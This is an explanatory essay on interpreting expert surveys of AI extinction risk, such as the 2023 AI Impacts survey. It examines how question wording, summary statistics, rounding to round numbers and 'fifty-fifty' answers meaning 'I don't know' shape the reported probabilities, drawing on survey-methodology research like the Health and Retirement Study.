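# Round numbers, fifty-fifty answers and small probabilities in expert surveys on AI catastrophe

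## What do the surveys ask, and what numbers do they report?

Several surveys have asked researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a comparably severe catastrophe. A prominent series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In every ESPAI round with published results, at least half of the respondents put the chance of such an outcome at 5 percent or more. The Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and practised forecasters similar questions in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT).

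Individual researchers also give their own estimates, which people in the industry call p(doom), short for the probability of doom. In September 2026 the head of alignment science at Anthropic, an AI company, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objected that the figure sounds scientific and gives authority to a claim that has no data behind it.

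These figures, whether from surveys or public remarks, are elicited probabilities, meaning probabilities that people state when asked. A stated probability can differ from what the person believes. Some respondents already have a considered view to report, but others have never put a number on the question and must produce one on the spot. That number may depend on habits that have nothing to do with AI.

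### How the 2023 survey worked

The figures here come from the October 2023 round of the AI Impacts survey. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, written in 2025, lists the results of the next round, from 2024, as "coming soon". Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report the 2023 round in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They tried to contact everyone who had published in 2022 at five leading conferences and one leading journal. They collected about 21,800 names and found 20,066 email addresses, of which 18,459 worked. Of the people at those working addresses, 2,778 answered at least one question, a response rate of 15 percent. Respondents could claim a $50 reward, and the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress.

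With a response rate of 15 percent, worried researchers may have been more likely to answer than unworried ones. Some refusals had to do with opinion. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part, arguing that their framing promotes the idea of AI as an existential threat. AI Impacts replies that few people can have quit in protest at the questions, since 95 percent of those who answered any question finished the survey. That figure does not show who ignored the email invitation. The dispute over whose beliefs the survey collected would remain even if every respondent expressed their beliefs perfectly as numbers.

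### The wording of the questions

The survey asked about extinction twice. The first question told respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning machines that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It then asked how good or bad the overall long-run effect on humanity would be. Respondents divided 100 percent probability among five outcomes. The best was "extremely good", for which the survey gave a rapid rise in human flourishing as an example, and the worst was "extremely bad", for which the example was human extinction.

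Near the end, each respondent received one of three questions about extinction itself. All three asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differed in the cause and the period:

- The general question named "future AI advances" as the cause and set no time limit.
- The loss-of-control question named "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".
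- The hundred-year question repeated the general one and added "within the next 100 years".

Chance decided who saw which. About half of the respondents got the general question, and about a quarter got each of the others.

Loss of control is one way AI advances could end in catastrophe, and the next 100 years are only part of the future, so a consistent respondent would never give a higher probability on the loss-of-control question or the hundred-year question than on the general question.

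The extinction questions were open-ended, so respondents could enter any number from 0 to 100, including 3, 7.5 or 0.02, and the format did not steer them towards round numbers. Some answers were not plain numbers. Where the meaning seemed clear, Grace and colleagues converted these, so that "10%" became 10 and "<20" became 20. The second conversion can overstate an estimate, because it records a respondent who meant "somewhere below 20" as answering 20. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which put a version of the general question to an audience at Harvard University, offered ranges such as 40 to 60 percent instead of a blank.

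### Median, mean, interquartile range and tail share

Hundreds of answers need a summary, and the choice of summary matters a good deal here. Suppose that seven people answer an extinction question with these percentages, in order of size:

0, 1, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50

The median is the middle answer when the answers are ranked by size, here the fourth, which is 5 percent. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of people, here 91 divided by 7, or 13 percent. The interquartile range is the span of the middle half of the answers. It runs from the lower quartile, which has a quarter of the answers below it, to the upper quartile, which has a quarter above it. Conventions differ slightly for short lists. A common one takes the middle of the three lowest answers and the middle of the three highest, which gives 1 and 20 percent, a width of 19 percentage points. The tail share is the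 fraction of respondents whose answer is at or above a threshold. Three of the seven answered 10 percent or more, so the tail share at that threshold is 43 percent.

Each row below changes a single answer in the original list and leaves the other six alone.

| Change | Mean | Median | Interquartile range (width) | Tail share at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0 | 5 | 19 | 43% |
| 50 becomes 99 | 20.0 | 5 | 19 | 43% |
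| 20 becomes 30 | 14.4 | 5 | 29 | 43% |
| 10 becomes 9 | 12.9 | 5 | 19 | 29% |
| One 5 becomes 8 | 13.4 | 8 | 19 | 43% |

One very worried respondent can add 7 points to the mean without changing the other statistics. The median doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest answers are, but it shifts when someone's answer crosses the middle of the list or, as here, becomes the new middle answer. A small change in one answer, from 10 to 9, cuts the tail share by a third, while a change from 50 to 99 doesn't affect it.

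### The reported figures

Grace and colleagues report these results for the three extinction questions in 2023, giving the width of the interquartile range but not its endpoints.

| Question | Respondents | Mean | Median | Interquartile range (width) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% | 19 points |
| Loss of control | 661 | 19.4% | 10% | 29 points |
| Hundred-year | 655 | 14.4% | 5% | 19.9 points |

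The means are two to three times the medians because, as in the invented list, most answers are low and a minority of high ones pull the mean up. The interquartile widths give rough estimates of the quartiles. On the general question, the lower quartile must lie between 0 and 5 percent, because it cannot exceed the median, and adding the width puts the upper quartile between 19 and 24 percent. Quartiles of 1 and 20 percent would fit the general question, and 0.1 and 20 percent would fit the hundred-year question. The middle half of the respondents thus ranges from people who consider the danger close to negligible to people who put it at about one in five.

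The loss-of-control question drew higher answers than the general question, although it describes a narrower event. Different people answered each question, so no individual contradicted themselves. But the gap of 3.2 points between the means is more than two and a half times its standard error (the typical size of a gap that random assignment alone would produce), and the 2022 round had the same order, with medians of 10 and 5. The wording evidently affects the answers. One median is double the other, but if most people answer in fives and tens, that is also the smallest difference possible.

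Grace and colleagues report that between 41.2 and 51.4 percent of respondents, depending on the extinction question, gave a probability of 10 percent or more. In one passage they write "greater than 10%" instead of "at least". That cannot be right for the 51.4 percent figure, because if more than half of a group had answered above 10 percent, the group's median would also be above 10 percent, and none of the three medians is.

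The question with five outcomes produced a milder picture. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the results for its 2,704 respondents:

| Outcome | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 23% | 10% |
| Good on balance | 29% | 25% |
| Roughly neutral | 21% | 20% |
| Bad on balance | 18% | 15% |
| Extremely bad | 9% | 5% |

The means add up to 100 because each person's answers do, but the medians add up to only 75 because the middle answer in each column can come from a different person. So the medians together don't represent one typical researcher's forecast.

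The median for the extremely bad outcome is again 5 percent, and 38 percent of respondents gave it at least a 10 percent chance. The mean is 9 percent, well below the means of 14 to 19 percent on the extinction questions, a difference that the medians alone would not show. Largely the same people answered both types of question. Perhaps having to leave room for four other outcomes discouraged very high answers, or perhaps some respondents count severe disempowerment as merely bad on balance. We cannot separate these explanations from the survey results.

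Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability given to the extremely bad outcome fell from 14 to 9 percent, and the share of respondents who gave it at least a 10 percent chance fell from 48 to 38 percent, but the median stayed at 5 percent.

Writers who cite the survey choose among these summaries, often without mentioning the others. Scientific American used the median and reported that half of the respondents predicted a probability of 5 percent or more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) used the mean of the hundred-year question, 14.4 percent. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) used the tail share, reporting that 37.8 to 51.4 percent of researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of consequences as serious as human extinction. All three figures accurately report the 2023 results, but they leave rather different impressions. Shorter versions also tend to omit part of the question.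 *The AI Risk Spectrum* calls its figure "extinction risk", but respondents gave a probability for extinction or severe disempowerment, and AI Impacts acknowledges that it does not know how much of that probability is for literal extinction.

### Round answers

The medians in both tables are multiples of 5. Survey researchers would suspect heaping, which means that many respondents gave one of a few round values, such as 0, 5, 10 or 50 percent. A median is normally an answer that someone gave, or the midpoint between two such answers, so heaping tends to produce round medians.

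Other results from 2023 strengthen the suspicion that respondents round their answers. Grace and colleagues report medians for the five outcomes in seven overlapping groups of respondents, such as those in industry, those in academia and those who studied in Asia. Of these 35 medians, 32 are multiples of 5. If people spread their answers evenly over the whole numbers, only about one in five would be. Some of this rounding may come from the task, since five numbers that must add up to 100 are easier to handle in multiples of 5. But the extinction questions don't require answers to add up to 100, and they show a similar pattern. When AI Impacts pools the three versions, the 45th percentile and the median are both 5 percent, so everyone between those points must have answered 5 percent.

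Public estimates also tend to be round numbers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists figures attributed to eleven well-known people, several of them as ranges. Among the listed numbers from 1 to 99 percent, the only one that is not a multiple of 5 is the 46 percent attributed to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher.

Respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had a median of 5 percent on the extinction questions, the same as the whole sample. The median was 9 percent among those who had thought a lot or a great deal. AI Impacts takes the first result as evidence that the headline figure is not due to people with a special interest in AI risk, and the argument is good on that point. But the lowest option on the scale of prior thought included the example "I can't remember thinking about this." A 5 from someone who chose that option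 might be a rough but sincere judgement, or it might be the number people write when they want to say "unlikely, but not impossible".

Respondents' answers could differ from their beliefs for three reasons. People round, so an answer of 5 percent may stand for any belief near 5 percent. Some people write 50 percent to mean that they do not know, rather than that the two outcomes are equally likely. And many people have trouble telling small probabilities apart, so someone who believes the chance is 1 in 20 may give the same low answer as someone whose belief, if they could express it, would be closer to 1 in 10,000.

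## How coarsely do people round the probabilities they state?

Much of the evidence on rounding comes from a survey unrelated to AI, the Health and Retirement Study. For this study, the University of Michigan has interviewed Americans over 50 every two years since 1992. Among other things, interviewers ask for the percent chance, from 0 to 100, of future events in three domains: personal health (such as living to 75), personal finances (such as losing one's job within a year) and the general economy (such as a depression in the United States within ten years).

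Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2018), in *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations*, analysed the seven rounds from 2002 to 2014, which cover 53 different questions and about 28,000 people. The average person gave 106.8 answers, enough to check whether someone who answers 5 percent to one question ever uses a number like 3 on another.

Two features of these interviews may encourage rounding. First, interviewers explain the scale with a weather example that uses round numbers. In the 2006 round, quoted in Ying (2017), *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys*, a person who thinks rain very unlikely might say 10 percent, and one who thinks it very likely might say 80. Second, people answer by speaking to an interviewer. *Video in Survey Interviews* reports that more people rounded at least one numerical answer in live video interviews than in a web survey. People filling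 in an online form about AI might therefore round somewhat less.

### The numbers people choose

Each row below gives the percentage of respondents who chose each kind of answer. The depression figures come from 2008, the last round with that question, and the others from 2014.

| Chance of | 0 | 1–4 | Other multiples of 5 | Other multiples of 10 | 50 | 96–99 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
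| Losing one's job within a year | 32.3 | 3.5 | 10.3 | 37.6 | 12.6 | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| Moving to a nursing home within 5 years | 40.0 | 2.8 | 10.2 | 30.4 | 11.3 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| Living to 75 | 6.4 | 0.6 | 11.5 | 41.4 | 22.6 | 0.6 | 13.6 |
| A US depression within 10 years | 4.4 | 0.5 | 14.1 | 40.9 | 19.4 | 0.6 | 13.7 |

"Other multiples of 10" excludes 0, 50 and 100, and "other multiples of 5" means 5, 15, 25 and so on. The remaining respondents gave no answer or, in very few cases, a number such as 7 or 33. Of those who answered, 96 percent gave a multiple of 5 on the job question and 98 percent on the depression question. Giustinelli and colleagues report similar results for five more questions. Across all nine, answers from 1 to 4 made up at most 3.5 percent of the total in any round, and answers from 96 to 99 at most 1 percent.

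Many people can give more precise probabilities than they usually do. In a typical survey round, between 43 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least one answer like 15 or 35 but nothing finer, while 26 to 34 percent used nothing finer than multiples of 10. Another 10 to 14 percent gave at least one answer between 1 and 4 or between 96 and 99. Only 4 to 6 percent gave no answers other than 0, 50 and 100.

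Older Europeans appear to round even more. Ying compared the 2006 American answers with those from a similar European survey in the same year. Depending on the question, multiples of 5 that are not multiples of 10 made up 5 to 18 percent of the American answers but only 1 to 4 percent of the European ones. The two surveys asked partly different questions.

### Finer answers near 0 and 100

People use finer numbers near the ends of the scale than in the middle. On the depression question, with all rounds combined, 22.8 percent of answers were 10, 20, 80 or 90, and 4.1 percent were 5, 15, 85 or 95. That is about 18 finer answers for every 100 coarser ones. In the middle of the scale, 17 percent of answers were 30, 40, 60 or 70, and 1.4 percent were 35, 45, 55 or 65, or about 8 for every 100. Having more people with beliefs near the ends would not by itself produce this difference, because each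 ratio is calculated within its own part of the scale.

The numbers 25 and 75 are an exception. They made up 8.3 percent of answers to the depression question, six times as many as 35, 45, 55 and 65. Giustinelli and colleagues suggest that people regard 25 and 75 as rounder than their neighbours because they correspond to "1 in 4" and "3 in 4".

Answers near 0 or 100 percent that are not multiples of 5, such as 2 or 97, become more common as an event becomes less likely. Several questions asked respondents for the chance that their own medical costs would exceed a certain amount over the next year. Such answers made up 1.7 percent of the total when the amount was $1,500, 3.3 percent when it was $3,000, and still only 7.1 percent when it was $8,000. Interviewers did not ask everyone every question, so the groups differ somewhat, but the pattern makes sense because higher costs are less likely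 and people need small numbers to state small probabilities. Questions about human extinction, where most answers are low, should therefore attract more 1s, 2s and 3s than the average question about health or money.

### How consistent each person is

Giustinelli and colleagues tested whether people keep their rounding habits by sorting respondents into seven categories, mostly by the most precise answer each gave to the 12 questions asked in every survey round. From one round to the next, 41 to 44 percent of people stayed in the same category, and about 80 percent stayed in the same or a neighbouring one. For 2002 compared with 2014, the figures were 39 and 78 percent.

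A good part of this stability, which the researchers call remarkable, would arise by chance, because about three quarters of respondents belong to two neighbouring categories: those whose finest answer is a multiple of 10 and those whose finest answer is another multiple of 5. If people's categories in 2004 and 2006 had been unrelated, about 30 percent would have matched, and about 71 percent would have been the same or neighbouring. The actual figures were 42 and 80 percent. This suggests that people do have rounding habits, but a person's category in one survey round only modestly predicts their category in the next.

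The categories also hide some of the consistency, because a single answer can change a person's category. Someone who gives only multiples of 10 in one interview and a single 35 in the next moves to a different category. Kleinjans and van Soest (2014), in *Rounding, focal point answers and nonresponse to subjective probability questions*, instead fitted a statistical model to answers to six questions from the same survey, and also found that people differ in their tendency to round.

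### From a single answer to a range of beliefs

If people have rounding habits, their other answers help to interpret any one answer. Manski and Molinari (2010) developed this idea with data from the 2006 round in *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys*, which Ying later replicated. They used all of a person's answers to infer how coarsely that person rounds, then replaced each answer with a rounding interval, the range of beliefs it could stand for. They treated a person as rounding to the nearest 10 if every answer was a multiple of 10 and at least one was not 0, 50 or 100. An answer of 30 from that person became the interval from 25 to 35.

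This version assumed that people round equally coarsely along the whole scale, and a single unusual answer could make someone look more precise than they are. Giustinelli and colleagues had seven rounds of data, so they could use a more careful method, which has two stages.

In the first stage, they work out each person's rounding unit separately for health, finances and the economy, and separately for the ends of the scale (below 25 and above 75) and the middle. For the ends, they proceed as follows:

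1. If at least two answers are not multiples of 5, the person rounds to the nearest 1 percent.
2. Otherwise, if at least two answers are not multiples of 10, the person rounds to the nearest 5.
3. Otherwise, if at least two answers are something other than 0 or 100, the person rounds to the nearest 10.
4. Otherwise, the person effectively uses only 0 and 100 there.

One answer of the required kind is enough if the person gave a similarly precise answer in another domain. The rules for the middle of the scale work the same way, with 25 and 50 as the coarsest rounding units.

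In the second stage, an answer from someone who rounds to the nearest 5 becomes an interval extending 2.5 points on either side of the answer. For someone who rounds to the nearest 10, the interval extends 5 points on either side. Answers from people who round to the nearest 1 are left unchanged. No interval extends below 0 or above 100.

Suppose that Anna and Ben both put the chance of losing their job within a year at 5 percent. Anna answered other questions about her finances with 1, 2, 3 and 20, while Ben answered with 10, 15, 20 and 85. Three of Anna's answers are not multiples of 5, so she rounds to the nearest 1 and her 5 means 5. All of Ben's answers are multiples of 5, so his 5 could stand for any belief from 2.5 to 7.5 percent, a threefold range. If Anna had given only one answer that was not a multiple of 5, say 2, and none on other topics, Giustinelli and colleagues would have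 treated her like Ben. Her 5 would then also mean 2.5 to 7.5, and her 2 would mean anything from 0 to 4.5.

The table shows the intervals for other low answers. It applies to people who round at least as coarsely in the middle of the scale as near the ends.

| Answer | Rounds to nearest 1 | Rounds to nearest 5 | Rounds to nearest 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 2.5 | 0 to 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 to 7.5 | 0 to 10 |
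| 10 | 10 | 7.5 to 12.5 | 5 to 15 |
| 20 | 20 | 17.5 to 22.5 | 15 to 25 |

A person who answers 0 may still think the event is possible. Someone who rounds to the nearest 10 percent will say 0 if they believe the chance is 4 percent and 10 if they believe it is 6 percent. So rounding can exaggerate the difference between two beliefs as well as hide it.

### How many people round to 5 or 10

Applying the first stage to the whole sample gives these rounding units near the ends of the scale, as percentages of respondents:

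| Rounding unit near 0 and 100 | Health | Finances | Economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest 1 | 11 | 23 | 9 |
| Nearest 5 | 26 | 32 | 25 |
| Nearest 10 | 46 | 37 | 49 |
| Only 0 and 100 | 13 | 8 | 8 |
| Unclear | 4 | 1 | 9 |

The finer rounding on questions about finances may be partly an artefact. The average person answered 66 questions about finances but only 19 about health and 22 about the economy, and people were classified as fine rounders if they gave two fine answers, however many questions they had answered. Still, people may well think more precisely about their own savings than about the national economy. Of the three domains, the economy is most like AI risk, because both concern events that affect a whole society. About half of the respondents rounded their answers about the economy to the nearest 10 even near the ends of the probability scale.

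People who round to the nearest 10% rarely answer 5%, so most 5% answers should come from people who round more finely. An answer of 10% could come from either group, so it is harder to interpret unless we know the person's other answers.

Each person's two units show the same pattern as the raw answers. Depending on the domain, 40 to 61 percent of people, about half on average, rounded more finely near the ends than in the middle, and only 3 to 7 percent did the reverse. The rules slightly favour this result, because a fine answer from anywhere on the scale in another domain can support a fine unit near the ends, while only answers from the middle can support a fine unit in the middle. But the rules cannot explain the pattern in the raw answers.

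More educated people and people with higher cognitive test scores rounded less in every domain, both near the ends of the scale and in the middle. The differences were modest. Giustinelli and colleagues give the example of white women in their fifties with a bachelor's degree. On health questions, the predicted share who round to the nearest 5 near the ends and the nearest 10 in the middle was 18 percent among women one standard deviation below the average cognitive score and 22 percent among those one standard deviation above it.

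The intervals for three questions in 2014 give a sense of how much precision is lost to rounding. The interval was at least 10 points wide for 37 percent of respondents on working full time after 62, 60 percent on living to 75, and 67 percent on whether mutual funds would rise in value within a year. These figures include people who did not answer, whose interval is the whole scale from 0 to 100. They made up almost 10 percent of respondents on the mutual fund question.

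### How far to trust the intervals

If someone rounds less than their other answers suggest, the method gives an interval that is wider than necessary but still contains their belief. If they round more, their belief may lie outside the interval. Giustinelli and colleagues consider the second error worse, so they usually require two fine answers before they infer a fine unit. In the published version of the paper, *Tail and center rounding of probabilistic expectations* (Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari, 2022), they report that they validated the approach on answers from the 2016 round.

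Even so, Anna's habits on financial questions might not carry over to a question about AI. Someone who distinguishes between 1 and 3 percent when thinking about losing a job may not be that precise about human extinction, and then it would be a mistake to take their 5 at face value. The method also doesn't work on a single answer, because a respondent who wrote 5 on an extinction question could be like Anna or like Ben.

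A survey's overall results can still be fairly accurate when the intervals for individuals are wide, because some people round up and others round down, and the errors partly cancel. Kleinjans and van Soest found that correcting for rounding, for uninformative answers of 50 and for missing answers had no large effect on the estimated distribution of beliefs. Their finding is less reassuring about statistics that depend on one point in the distribution, such as the share of people at or above 10 percent.

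### Simplification and vagueness

People might round for two different reasons. One is simplification, where someone has a precise belief, such as 7 percent, but says 5 because it is easier to say or because 7 sounds too exact. The other is vagueness, where someone has no precise belief. They may feel that the chance is somewhere between 2 and 10 percent and choose 5 as a convenient number in that range.

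A rounding interval means different things in the two cases. If someone rounds to simplify, the interval contains the exact probability they have in mind, but a vague belief is itself a range. The interval still works if it contains that whole range, as Giustinelli and colleagues point out, but the range may be much wider. If Ben's 5 stands for "anywhere from 1 to 20 percent", an interval from 2.5 to 7.5 makes his answer look much more precise than it is.

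Patterns of round answers cannot show whether people round because their beliefs are vague or because they want to simplify a precise belief, since both produce the same 5s and 10s. Manski and Molinari therefore proposed asking people why they had rounded. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2019), in *Precise or Imprecise Probabilities?*, tried something similar with participants in the Health and Retirement Study. They asked people for their chance of developing dementia, then asked whether that number was exact or rounded. Those who said it was rounded could then give either an exact number or a range. Nearly half of all respondents had imprecise beliefs, and almost a third of those with precise beliefs had rounded them. By rough arithmetic, vagueness was about three times as common as simplification.

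In July 2024 the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, asked households to divide 100 percent among possible ranges of inflation. *Uncertainty and Rounding in Expectation Surveys* (Dovern and Glas, 2025) reports that 92 percent of the households used only multiples of 5, though the need to reach a total of 100 probably contributed. The Bundesbank then told people that they seemed to have rounded and asked for the main reason. Of the 2,174 who replied, 41 percent said the round numbers reflected their actual expectations, 24 percent had wanted to simplify their answer, 14 percent had been uncertain and 7 percent had wanted to save time.

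Some people who gave that last reply may have believed the chance was exactly 20 percent, without rounding, but someone who believed only that it was "about 20 percent" could honestly have given the same reply. The German figures may therefore undercount vagueness, whereas the dementia study let people show it directly by giving a range.

Dovern and Glas also compared people's stated reasons for rounding with how widely they had spread their probabilities over the possible inflation rates. Households that rounded more tended to have wider spreads, although other research finds the opposite among professional forecasters. But people who said they had rounded because they were uncertain did not have wider spreads than the rest. Dovern and Glas therefore advise against treating round answers as a measure of uncertainty.

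However, their measure captures uncertainty about inflation, which differs from vagueness about a probability. Someone who tosses a fair coin doesn't know how it will land but knows that the chance of heads is exactly 50 percent. Extinction questions ask only for the probability of an event, so the relevant vagueness is about that probability, and the spread of an inflation forecast is at best an indirect sign of it.

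*Uncertainty causes rounding* (Ruud, Schunk and Winter, 2013) reports an experiment that varied how uncertain participants were about the quantity they had to state. Greater uncertainty led to more rounding. This is better evidence of a cause than people's own explanations for rounding, though it comes from an experimental task and not from a survey about the future. *Uncertainty and Rounding in Expectation Surveys* (Dovern, 2026) registers a planned trial that would test the effect with real forecasts. Some respondents would receive information about the range of inflation or about experts' predictions, and the trial would measure whether they then round more or less.

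The published version of the dementia study, *Precise or Imprecise Probabilities* (Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari, 2022), reports that people's first answers tended to overstate small probabilities and understate large ones, compared with the numbers or ranges they gave after the follow-up questions. Rounding to the nearest 5 would not by itself raise small probabilities, since beliefs of 3 and 7 both become 5. If people answer extinction questions in the same way, more of the beliefs behind an answer of 5 lie below 5 than above it, and some may lie below 2.5, outside the interval that Ben's answer would receive.

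## When does 50 percent mean "I don't know"?

Rounding explains some answers of 50. A person who rounds to the nearest 25 will say 50 for any belief between about 37 and 63 percent. But people also answer 50 when few of them can believe the chance is in that range. In 2002 the Health and Retirement Study asked respondents over 84 for the chance that they would live to 100. Few people of that age do, yet 16 percent of the respondents answered 50, as Hudomiet and Willis (2012) report in *Estimating Second Order Probability Beliefs from Subjective Survival Data*.

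Psychologists' explanation is that "fifty-fifty" can mean "I have no idea" in everyday English, and someone who thinks of that phrase may write down 50. This is an uninformative fifty, an answer that expresses not knowing. Its rounding interval, if we give it one at all, runs from 0 to 100.

When most answers to a question are low, answers of 50 percent that mean "I don't know" distort the results more than ordinary rounding does. Rounding errors partly cancel, but an uninformative 50 on an extinction question is far above most other answers, with no equally large error in the other direction to offset it.

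### Experiments with scales and wording

In the 1990s, several surveys asked people for the probability of fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer or from smoking. The answers formed a small peak, or "blip", at 50. *Fifty-fifty=50%?* (Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin, 1999) reports two studies of this blip. The studies compared an open-ended format with a response scale that displayed the possible answers, and the blip appeared only in the open-ended format.

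Anyone who really believed in a 50 percent chance could also have chosen 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, so it is hard to attribute the blip to a group of unusually worried people. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin conclude that the open-ended format leads some people to use 50 to mean that they have no idea. But the experiment doesn't show what those people believed, because a person with no idea still has to choose a point on the scale, and that choice may depend as much on the scale's layout as on any belief about breast cancer.

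Bruine de Bruin, Fischhoff and colleagues (2000) then looked for the conditions that enlarge the blip, using a large sample of adolescents and adults. In *Verbal and Numerical Expressions of Probability* they report three results:

- People said 50 less often when a question asked what percentage of a population would suffer some harm than when it asked for the risk to one individual.
- Children, less educated adults and people who were less comfortable with numbers said 50 more often.
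- Events over which people felt they had little control drew more 50s.

These results support conflicting expectations about how often 50 percent means "I don't know" in AI surveys. Researchers who publish at leading AI conferences are highly educated and used to numbers, which should make uninformative fifties rarer among them than among the general public. But the extinction questions in the AI Impacts survey are open-ended, the format that produced the blip. They also concern a single event with no population of similar cases, so they are hard to rephrase as "what percentage of...". Individuals also have very little control over extinction, and one of the three versions of the question is explicitly about loss of control.

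The share of 50s in the Health and Retirement Study varies a good deal by topic, as examples in *What can we learn from the fifties?* (Gouret, 2015) show. In 1998, 32 percent of respondents put the chance of double-digit inflation within ten years at exactly 50, and 26 percent did so for a major depression. In 2014, only 11 to 13 percent answered 50 for losing their job or moving to a nursing home. This fits the finding about control, since people can do something about their own job and nothing about inflation, but it is weak support because people also know more about their own job. When asked about living to 75, 22 to 25 percent of respondents answered 50, and a chance near 50 is a sensible belief for many people.

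### Asking people what they meant

The experiments infer ignorance from the pattern of answers, but researchers can also ask people directly whether they know the chances. In *Measuring risk perceptions*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012) had 1,020 people judge their probability of living or dying in the next ten years, then say whether the number was a good estimate or whether they did not know the chances. People who had answered 50 chose "don't know" more often than those who had given other probabilities. People with less education or weaker number skills answered 50 more often, and in the statistical analysis their more frequent "don't know" responses accounted for this.

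The study also checked whether "don't know" meant anything. Older and sicker people should give lower chances of survival, so well-founded answers should vary with age, illness and visits to specialists. Answers that people had explained as "don't know" were less closely related to these factors than answers they had called good estimates. Some relationship remained, so even the "don't know" answers may have contained some information.

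Bruine de Bruin and Carman asked everyone their follow-up question, so they could compare answers of 50 with other answers. The much larger Health and Retirement Study asks a follow-up only of people who answer 50. According to *Section P*, the codebook for the study's 2008 expectations questions, interviewers asked people who had put their chance of living to 75 at 50 percent whether they thought the two outcomes were about equally likely or were "just unsure about the chances". The table shows the replies for three questions, with Gouret's stock market figures for the same year.

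| Question in 2008 | People who received the follow-up | "Just unsure" | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living to 75 (under 65s) | 613 | 338 | 55% |
| Living to a later age, from 80 to 100 (people 65 to 89) | 1,094 | 639 | 58% |
| Working full-time after 62 | 519 | 302 | 58% |
| Mutual fund shares rising within a year | 3,399 | 2,124 | 62% |

Hudomiet and Willis put the share at about two thirds for the survival questions, a little above these counts, so the shares are similar across very different topics. The Health and Retirement Study's *HRS 2020 -- Section P* (2020) still includes the question, with the same two options.

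### Being unsure without being ignorant

The share of 50s that express no belief may be lower than around 60 percent, because "unsure about the chances" can describe both someone who has no idea and someone who thinks the chance is somewhere around a half, perhaps between 40 and 60 percent. The second person holds the kind of vague belief that Giustinelli and colleagues found in nearly half of their respondents on dementia, and 50 is a fair summary of it.

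In the 2008 interviews, only a random half of the people who answered 50 to the survival questions got the "equally likely or unsure" follow-up. Interviewers asked the other half whether 50 was an exact number or whether they were "rounding or approximating". Among people aged 65 to 89, 337 said it was exact and 756 said it was approximate. Interviewers then asked those who said it was approximate what range they had in mind, and on average it ran from about 41 to 63 percent.

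People were assigned a follow-up question at random, so the two halves should contain about the same share of people with no idea. In the first half, 58 percent called themselves unsure. If all of them had no idea, a similar share of the other half should have failed to name a range or named one close to 0 to 100. But only 15 percent of that half said they did not know the range, and the average range was far narrower than the whole scale. Many people who call themselves "unsure" therefore seem able to place the chance somewhere in the middle when asked differently.

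People may invent their ranges in response to the range question. The phrase "had in mind" implies that they already had numbers in mind, and a person who has just said 50 will naturally build a range around 50. Hudomiet and Willis describe a similar result from another survey, in which Manski and Molinari asked people for ranges. The researchers expected wider ranges from people who had answered 50 than from those who had given other round numbers, but found no strong pattern of that kind. Either many 50s are about as informative as other round answers, or people invent ranges as readily as they invent numbers.

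An "equally likely" reply may also mean "I don't know". Someone with no evidence either way may reason that neither outcome has an advantage, so both must be equally likely. That person has no more information than someone who answers "unsure", and either might easily give the other's answer on another day.

Some people do hold beliefs about AI that are close to 50 percent. Paul Christiano's reported estimate is 46 percent, and a respondent with the same belief who rounds to the nearest 10 would write 50. Discarding every answer of 50 would also remove this respondent's real estimate.

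### Answers that contradict each other

Gouret found a way to detect some uninformative answers without asking people what they meant. He used data from three rounds of the Survey of Economic Expectations, a telephone survey of Americans, between July 1999 and March 2001. Interviewers told people to imagine a $1,000 investment in a diversified mutual fund and asked for the lowest and highest amounts it could be worth in a year. They then asked for probabilities, starting with the chance that the investment would be worth more than some threshold.

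Suppose Clara says the investment's lowest possible value is $1,000 and its highest is $1,150. Under the survey's rules, the first threshold is then $900. Because she has said the investment can't fall below $1,000, she should put the chance that it will be worth more than $900 at or near 100 percent. An answer of 50 percent would contradict the minimum she gave.

Gouret makes some allowance for loose language. Clara may call a value "lowest possible" even if the investment has up to a 10 percent chance of falling to or below it, so any answer from 90 to 100 agrees with what she said before. An answer of 50 is still at least 40 points too low, and Gouret classifies it as uninformative. If the threshold is above the highest value a person named, the answer should be between 0 and 10.

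Of the 1,651 people in the survey, 1,231 answered all the necessary questions, and 236 of those gave 50 percent as their first probability. Gouret identified 64 percent of these 236 answers as uninformative: 56 of 80 in the first round, 44 of 66 in the second and 50 of 90 in the third.

Gouret treats these shares as minimums, because the method can never show that an answer of 50 is informative. If the threshold is outside the range a person named, a 50 always counts as uninformative. If the threshold is inside the range, any probability from 0 to 100 could be consistent with the earlier answers, so the 50 remains unclassified. The other 86 answers of 50 are all unclassified for this reason.

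The published counts allow a rough guess at how many of the unclassified 50s were real estimates. When the threshold was outside the range people had named, 17 percent still answered 50, even though it made no sense (150 of 878). When the threshold was inside the range, 24 percent answered 50 (86 of 353). If ignorance produces 50s at the same rate in both situations, it accounts for about 60 of the 86 unclassified answers and leaves 26 real estimates, or 11 percent of all the 50s. That assumption is debatable, since people who name a wide range may know less about the stock market than others, or may have a better sense of how much it can move.

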